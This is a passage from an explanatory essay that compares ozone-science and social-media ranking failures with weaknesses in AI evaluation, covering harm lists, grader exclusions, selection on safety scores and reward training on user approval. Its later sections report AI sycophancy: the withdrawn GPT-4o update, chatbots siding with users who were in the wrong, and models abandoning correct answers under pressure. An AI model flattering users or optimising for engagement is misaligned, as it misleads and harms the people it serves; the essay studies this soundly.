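Joseph Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on Schmidt's article, he recalled that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data with nobody looking at it. He thought the system should have reported how much data it was setting aside each month. His account is hard to reconcile with that of Bhartia and McPeters, who say that staff found the problem within hours of processing the data. Even Farman, though, granted that NASA had not deleted anything.

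Schmidt blames poor communication more than faith in algorithms. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm Halley Bay's low values. The centre did not run the satellites, and there is no record that his question reached the people who did. But the choice of profiles also mattered, because it made the most important readings look like errors. That choice was reasonable in 1978, since nobody had measured a profile like those that appeared in 1983.

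The models had failed for a related reason. The modellers had left out reactions that happen on cloud particles in the stratosphere over Antarctica. These clouds form in winter, when a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there. The reactions put chlorine into a form that destroys ozone much faster when the sunlight returns. The 1974 theory identified the cause about ten years before anyone reported the low readings from Antarctica, but it gave little idea of where the worst damage would be or how quickly it would come.

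### Labelling refrigerants in 1930

Imagine that a company in 1930 asks the best chemists and doctors of the day to label every known refrigerant harmful or harmless. It gives the labels to a learning algorithm, along with each substance's chemical properties. A few of the entries might be:

| Refrigerant | Danger near the user | Label in 1930 | Depletes ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | Toxic | Harmful | No |
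| Sulphur dioxide | Toxic | Harmful | No |
| Propane | Flammable | Harmful | No |
| Carbon dioxide | Little | Harmless | No |
| CFC-11 | Little | Harmless | Yes |
| CFC-12 | Little | Harmless | Yes |

The algorithm fits the labels perfectly. The rule it has learned is "toxic or flammable near the user".

The company now tests the rule on new substances, and it agrees with the experts every time. By the rule of three, after 100 substances the rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%, and after 10,000 it could be at most 0.03%. This uncertainty is *sampling error*, and more labels reduce it. But suppose that a fifth of the substances are long-lived chlorine compounds that the experts call harmless. The algorithm is then wrong about a fifth of them, however many labels it has. In general,

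error about actual harm ≤ disagreement with the experts + the experts' own error

and more labels of the same kind reduce only the first term on the right. The second is an error in the concept of harm that the experts are using.

Giving the algorithm each substance's chlorine content and lifetime in the air would not help either, because it would learn nothing new about harm from these facts as long as the experts ignored them. A more capable algorithm might even do worse, because if it inferred the chlorine reactions and classified CFC-12 as harmful, the company would count that as a mistake and train it to stop.

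Sampling error and concept error also look different to someone checking the raters' labels. When raters are careless or the cases are hard, they disagree, which warns the checker of a problem. The experts of 1930 would have agreed almost unanimously that CFC-12 was safe, so their labels would have given no such warning. No expert at the time knew enough to correct the others, whereas in the earlier example of the blood pressure tablets, a better-informed rater could have corrected the mistaken majority because the danger was printed on the drug's label.

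It might have helped to ask where the gas goes after it leaks and what it does there. Nobody could have answered those questions for CFC-12, so its label would have been "unknown" instead of "harmless".

### The exemption for feedstocks

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments banned the most damaging ones worldwide from 2010. The limits do not cover feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories convert into other chemicals. According to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), this exemption rested on the expectations that factories would use less feedstock over time and that only about 0.5% of it would escape, as a treaty panel had estimated for well-designed and well-managed plants.

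Neither expectation held. The best current estimate is that 3.6% escapes, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride, and reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, the higher leak rate and the growth in use imply emissions roughly 19 times what the 0.5% figure would give for the amount used in 2000.

Measurements of the air revealed the error. Other uses of carbon tetrachloride ended in 2010, but tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the atmosphere each year, more than leaks of 0.5%, by-products from making PVC, and old landfills could explain.

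Reimann and colleagues projected when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level. They estimated 2066 if leaks are 0.5% from 2024 onwards, and 2073 if leaks continue at the current rate. The delay is about seven years, with a range of six to eleven, and it depends on guesses about demand. For example, they assumed that production of carbon tetrachloride will grow by 4% a year until 2034 and then level off.

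Much of that demand comes from attempts to fix an earlier oversight. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and do not deplete ozone, but they are very powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down. Some of the compounds now replacing HFCs are made from carbon tetrachloride, which depletes ozone when it leaks. Each replacement avoided the harm that had ruled out its predecessor, but either caused a different harm or required a harmful chemical to make.

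The treaty has nonetheless worked well. According to the 2022 international assessment, as summarised by Carbon News, ozone itself would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies did not change. Ozone can recover before chlorine does, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes this to unusual weather and says that recovery is still on track. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, so one year's hole is weak evidence about the trend.

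The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), it also covers how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone. Scientists are therefore studying that effect before anyone has tried the proposal on a large scale, which nobody did for CFCs.

Finding the next error will still depend on measuring the air. The treaty's members met in November 2026 and discussed another gap, between the emissions of one HFC that countries report and what scientists observe. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

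### Harm lists, third parties and filters in AI evaluation

Yu and colleagues found that most AI safety benchmarks test only for harms that their designers listed in advance. AIR 2024, for example, covers only what some regulator or company had already written down. Even a long list can miss harms outside it, as the 1930 labels did, because more prompts of the same kind reduce only sampling error.

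These lists do include some tests for harm to people other than the user, such as tests for help with weapons, defamation or leaks of private information. They are most likely to omit harms in which the user means well, the text names no victim, and the damage depends on how many other people are doing the same thing.

Hiring software is a possible example. Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five are built on one model and make identical mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's own test would show 90% accuracy in both cases, and a rater who examined rejections one at a time could not tell the two cases apart. Real tools would probably fall somewhere in between, as human recruiters do when they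 share prejudices.

AI evaluation also has an equivalent of NASA's flags. An automated grader sometimes fails to return a usable grade, and evaluators may leave those answers out. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 of a model's answers, leaves out 200, and finds that 98 of the other 9,800 are harmful, a rate of 1%. For the next version, 800 answers have no usable grade, and 92 of the remaining 9,200 are harmful, again 1%. If half of the 600 extra exclusions were harmful, the new version's true rate would be about 3.9%. The remedy is the one Farman wanted, which is to report how much data the system sets aside and have someone look at it when the amount jumps.

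The South Pole station shows that reference data can also be wrong. When an automated grader and a human expert disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Developers usually assume it is the grader, and when GPT-4o and clinicians disagreed about chats on suicide risk, the clinicians were probably right more often than not. NASA's team resolved its disagreement by getting new readings, and a developer could ask a second group of experts who have not seen the first group's grades.

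The same failure occurs in AI wherever developers define safety by a fixed list or by raters' labels, because the harm lies outside the question the testers asked. It does not apply to harms already on the list, where more and better testing does help. Unlike the refrigerator industry, AI developers who keep records of conversations, with users' consent, can grade old answers again as soon as someone thinks of a new kind of harm, much as NASA reprocessed the readings it had flagged. This works only for harms that leave some trace in the text.

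### Which untested harms deserve a test

Nobody can test for every harm a chatbot might conceivably cause, and people who reason from theory will often raise false alarms. Ozone research also produced wrong theories. Rowland and Molina first estimated that the damage would be negligible. After the hole appeared, scientists proposed two explanations that did not involve CFCs: that ozone-poor air had risen from below, and that the loss followed the solar cycle. Farman argued against the first because winds and temperatures over Halley Bay had not changed while ozone fell. Scientists did not establish that chlorine was responsible until they made research flights over Antarctica in 1987.

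The 1974 theory deserved attention before anyone had observed ozone loss because it was specific. Lovelock and McCarthy had shown how much CFC was in the air and that it was staying there. Chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory. The theory also led to forecasts of ozone loss that instruments could check, though this would take years. A general suspicion that CFCs might be harming the atmosphere would have had none of these advantages, and regulators would have been right not to ban anything because of it.

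The American response was also limited at first. Regulators banned CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes existed, but allowed them in refrigerators, where the older alternatives were dangerous. Little would have been lost if the theory had turned out to be wrong.

The worry about hiring tools is specific enough to check now. A researcher could run the applications of 1,000 qualified people through all five tools and count how many people every tool rejects. The count would almost certainly be zero if the tools' mistakes were independent, and about 100 if they were identical. A researcher can't do the same for a worry that AI will "erode trust" until someone specifies whose trust, in what, and by what steps.

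## When the measure is also the target: engagement-ranked feeds

Midgley's test of CFC-12 did not change the gas, but the measure of a social media feed's success also determines what the feed shows. Software predicts which posts will get a reaction, shows those posts first, and uses the reactions to improve its predictions. The usual justification is that people react to what they value.

### How a feed is ranked

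When someone opens the app, the software gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows, and often from others too. For each post, it estimates the chance that this person will like it, reply to it, watch its video and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(watch) + …

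In April 2023, Twitter's ranking formula covered ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

The weights can matter more than the predictions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A friend's news about a new job has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. A politician's insult has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 1.08 = 1.10 and ranks first. With equal weights, the friend's news would rank first, with 0.21 to the insult's 0.06.

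### Reading a proxy and maximising it

Let the value of a post be how much the user would, on reflection, want to have seen it. Engagement is a proxy for value, so

score = value + error

Here are six invented posts:

| Post | Value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's news | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Flood warning | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Recipe | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Film review | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Celebrity rumour | 3 | +4 | 7 |
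| Political insult | 1 | +8 | 9 |

A researcher who only reads the scores gets the right average, because the errors cancel out and the mean score and mean value are both 5. But a feed with room for two posts will show the insult and the rumour, whose scores average 8 and whose values average 2. Two posts picked at random would, on average, have a value of 5.

In this example the worst posts have the largest errors, but selection favours large errors even when they are unrelated to value. Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances σ_V² and σ_E². Among posts with score s, the average error is

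s × σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

If value and error have equal variance, half of any high score is error, on average. With both variances set to 1, the best of 1,000 posts will score about 4.6, twice its expected value of 2.3. That post is still far better than average, so maximising an imperfect proxy can do a lot of good.

It does harm when error and value pull strongly enough in opposite directions. If c is the covariance between them, which is negative when worse posts tend to have larger errors, the average value of posts with score s is

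s × (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_E² + 2c)

Once c falls below −σ_V², posts with higher scores are worse on average. This could happen in a feed if anger produces many more replies than interest does.

*Optimisation pressure*, the selection of outputs for a high score on a measure, also changes the outputs available to select. People who want an audience learn which posts do well and write more posts like them.

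### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in a post that he was changing the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for our well-being, whereas passively watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The new measure was therefore supposed to track users' welfare better than the old ones.

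In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that show how the company quantified this goal. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the documents, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or simple reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew each other. A quarrel in the comments could receive as many points as a conversation between friends.

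Company researchers warned in internal memos that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. One 2019 report describes a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new ranking. In 2020 Facebook dropped part of the formula for civic and health posts. According to an employee's note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the flawed measure that the removal was meant to correct.

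A critic of the company chose which of these documents to copy, and they mostly record what employees believed. Facebook replied that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are good evidence that staff saw the measure going wrong, but much weaker evidence of how much it changed politics in any country.

### Feeds compared with what users say they want

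Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. The researchers had preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

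Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, 46% in the ranked feed expressed such hostility, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that a company would want them to come back.

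When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but preferred the chronological feed for political tweets (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

Ranking posts by what people say they want, instead of by engagement, has its own drawback. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per participant by how much that participant said they wanted to see each one. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally wanted largely avoided the problem. The exercise is a poor guide to what a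 company could do with all its posts, because each participant's set of tweets was so small and half of it had already been selected for engagement.

A Stanford study compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with users' general values instead of their opinions of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts on the users' feeds. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

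Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies tracked their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, that 6.8% would carry about two thirds of the total weight. The explanation is plausible but not well tested. The researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, and they say an experiment is still needed.

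X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a comment in which Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". X had since multiplied the weight of replies to friends' posts by 15, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but if the figure is even roughly right, much of the problem came from one weight that the company could change at any time.

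Other research also finds a gap between what people choose and what they endorse. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to their own values, and the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to follow recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed the content more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

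These studies show that people's stated preferences differ from what they click on, and that engagement ranking follows only the clicks. They don't show that stated preferences are the more accurate measure of what people want. People may claim to want serious news because it sounds better, and economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say.

### Experiments that changed the feed

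Researchers have to change a feed's ranking to find out whether it harms people. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people and hid toxic posts and comments from half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those people spent 9% less time on Facebook, and their own posts there became about 30% less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, but they seemed to want more money to read another hateful post than a neutral one. Posts that were only profane also drew people to the comments, but people didn't seem to mind reading them. Both kinds of toxicity raised engagement, and the hateful kind probably made people worse off.

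Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 people used a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed, or one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with the engagement-ranked feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

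Two experiments on larger platforms used browser extensions to reorder people's real feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in people's X feeds for a week. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change measurably, but with 1,256 participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

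Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months, with 9,386 people. On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. Use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so many participants presumably still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. The full effect may therefore be larger.

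An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny for one person. But Piccardi and colleagues compare their result of about 2 degrees to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which makes it sound much more important. Its importance depends on how long the effect lasts, which a one-week experiment can't show.

### The 2020 election experiments

The strongest evidence against the idea that ranking causes polarisation comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), consenting users got a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months, and they spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer's summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), uncivil content on Facebook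 fell by almost half and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, but polarisation did not change significantly.

Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts, or cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on polarisation either. In another, people deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, and the effect on polarisation was close to zero. These trials were larger than most later ones. If Facebook's ranking had been making individual Americans much more polarised from month to month, the trials would probably have detected it.

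Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, note that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the study period, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group had an unusual version of the feed. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. This undermines the finding that ordinary ranking protects people from such sources, but gives less reason to doubt the finding on polarisation.

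Switching a ranked feed off may not undo the effects of switching it on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no difference. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

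That result fits the null findings from 2020, because almost everyone in those trials had used the ranked feed for years. But only 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may be easier or harder to influence than other people. The ranking did not affect polarisation or life satisfaction. A shift towards conservative views is not a harm in itself, though many people would object to a company's software causing it without telling users.

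The hardest objection to test is that these experiments change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrier posts because of ranking, people with a chronological feed see those posts too. Studies of leaded petrol had the same problem, because the comparison group was breathing the same air. An experiment on a whole country's feeds could avoid this, but nobody has run one.

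The evidence on mental health is also unsettled. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of ranking on well-being. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so if the finding is right, something other than engagement ranking caused the decline.

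Researchers have shown that engagement ranking can promote angry and hostile posts, and that it departs from what people say they want, particularly in politics. Short experiments show small effects on attitudes. Researchers still dispute whether engagement ranking causes lasting harm to mental health or politics, and the evidence is far weaker than for rofecoxib or lead.

### Which AI products are selected this way

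Some chatbots choose replies by predicted engagement, much as ranked feeds choose posts. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to companion characters, described training a reward model on users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep them talking. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent one that scored well. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Longer conversations may mean that people enjoyed the company or that the chatbot had become harder to leave, and the score does not show which.

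The best of four drafts typically scores about one standard deviation above average, whereas the best of 1,000 posts scores more than three above. But a developer can train the model on the scores, so that all its drafts tend to score higher. A chatbot can also produce whatever keeps a particular user talking, while a feed can only show posts that somebody has written.

General assistants are a less clear case. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares less about how much time people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they get done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But people may return because they got good help with a tax form or because they can no longer write an email alone. Developers also train assistants on users' approval, a measure with its own errors.

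A company's statement of its goals is weak evidence of what it selects for. Zuckerberg's aims in 2018 were also good, and he said he was willing to have people spend less time on Facebook to achieve them. It would be more informative to know which metrics a company uses to decide whether a new version of a chatbot replaces the old one, and what it does when retention rises while another measure falls. There is much less pressure to increase engagement with software that an employer buys to check invoices, because the employer gains nothing when staff spend longer using it.

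### Choosing a model by its safety score

Choosing the version with the best score exaggerates safety results as well as engagement results. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions of a model, all of which give a harmful answer to 2% of prompts, and tests each on 1,000 prompts. The results will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically show a failure rate of about 1.2%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its test result, the real failure rate will be two thirds higher than the published one, even though nobody cheated and the test was fair to each version.

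Retesting the winner on new prompts corrects this, because its luck will not carry over, but retesting does not correct an error in the grader, such as the bias toward apologetic phrasing that *Safer or Luckier?* found. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 20 versions, or trains a model on such a grader's scores, the resulting model is likely to be more apologetic, and the grader will score it highly on the new prompts too. Only a check without the same bias would reveal the problem.

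The mechanism behind engagement-ranked feeds is also present in AI evaluation whenever a developer trains on a score or uses it to choose between versions of a model. The damage depends on the kind of error in the score. Random errors mostly make a model look better than it is, whereas an error that favours harmful answers can make the model worse the more the developer optimises for the score.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one measure out of training and selection. It could ask a random sample of users, a month after they started, whether the chatbot had been good for them, and withhold the answers from the teams that build it. If engagement goes up while the answers get worse, the developer has a warning. But it will be tempted to cancel any release that lowers this measure, and after enough cancellations it will be selecting on that measure too and will need another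 that it hasn't used.

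## When people rate highly the AI answers that may harm them

People tend to approve of answers that take their side, so training a chatbot on approval can teach it *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This can happen even though approval looks like a better measure to train on than engagement. Someone who presses thumbs-up has at least formed an opinion of the answer, while people can click on a post without thinking.

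### From a thumbs-up to a change in behaviour

A man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister for arriving late to their father's birthday dinner, and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot could tell him that his anger was justified or suggest that he apologise.

The developer collects ratings of many answers like these from users or paid raters, trains a reward model to predict the ratings, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training eventually changes how the chatbot answers everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

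As with the advice on blood pressure tablets, an error that raters share survives however many of them there are. Here the shared error is a liking for agreement. Suppose that each rating is

rating = quality + b × agreement + noise

Agreement is 1 if the answer takes the user's side and 0 if it doesn't. b is the number of points agreement adds to a given person's rating, and noise covers everything else. Averaging many ratings shrinks the noise but not b, unless people who dislike agreement offset those who like it.

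Suppose the advice to apologise is better by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, agreement adds 1 point on average, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.5. The answer that takes the man's side then has an expected lead of 0.5 points. It gets the higher score 59% of the time with one rating of each answer, and 99% of the time with 100 ratings of each. If agreement added nothing, the advice to apologise would have the expected lead, and more ratings would make it more likely to score higher.

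How much the error changes the chatbot depends on how hard the developer trains it. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. The model that scores best under that rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward model's score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the answer that takes the user's side, which makes the gap between the two scores about 1. A chatbot that took the user's side in 30% of such cases before training would do so in 76% of them afterwards if β is 0.5, and in 98% if β is 0.2. More than a quarter of the raters preferred the other answer, but the chatbot now hardly ever gives it.

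### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

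OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

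As a made-up example, suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 and the thumbs data raise it by 1.5. If only the primary signal counts, training discourages flattery. If the two signals have equal weight, the score changes by −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so training encourages it.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

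The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on what people liked in the moment. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had taught the model to flatter, we would expect it to do well in a trial that counted the same kind of ratings. The testers probably noticed something because they were using a different standard.

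OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible. It omits the weights of the reward signals and any count of people harmed, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The quick reversal is only partly reassuring, because this version was sycophantic enough for the problem to become obvious in a weekend. A smaller shift, spread over several updates, could have passed the same tests without anyone objecting.

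### Advice about other people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 American participants, on whether people rate sycophantic answers highly even when those answers affect them for the worse. The final version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment with 801 more.

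In the first experiment, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The added experiment used the same disputes, but some people were told that the reply came from a human. In the remaining experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

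The table gives the difference that the sycophantic replies made, in points on 7-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
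| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Cheng and colleagues looked for traits that changed the effect of sycophancy on ratings, such as age, gender, personality and attitude to AI, and found none. This is what we would expect if raters shared the same error, and hiring a different mix of raters from the same population would not remove it. People also called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other chatbot, so they apparently did not realise that it was flattering them.

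The experiments did not include a neutral reply for comparison. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified, whatever it was. Some of those people may have been right, and persuading them to apologise would not have helped them. The imagined disputes are better evidence because many uninvolved readers had already judged them, though those readers were on a Reddit forum with its own norms. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later made peace.

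*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical replies rather than the flattering ones.

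Ordinary chatbots often take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people whom other forum users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

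After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70). They also came to see taking a personal problem to the chatbot as nearly as good as taking it to friends and family.

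The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The study found no significant effect on feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility or the tendency to rate oneself above others, which were three of its four main outcomes. Participants spent as much time with other people as before. The result justifies a longer trial, but it doesn't prove lasting harm.

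In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A single reward model fitted to these choices would favour the sycophantic style for everyone, including the 45.4% who chose something else.

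### Accuracy and approval

Flattery matters in a different way when an answer can be plainly wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their instructions. One was to put accuracy before agreement, two were to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, their final accuracy was very different:

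| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

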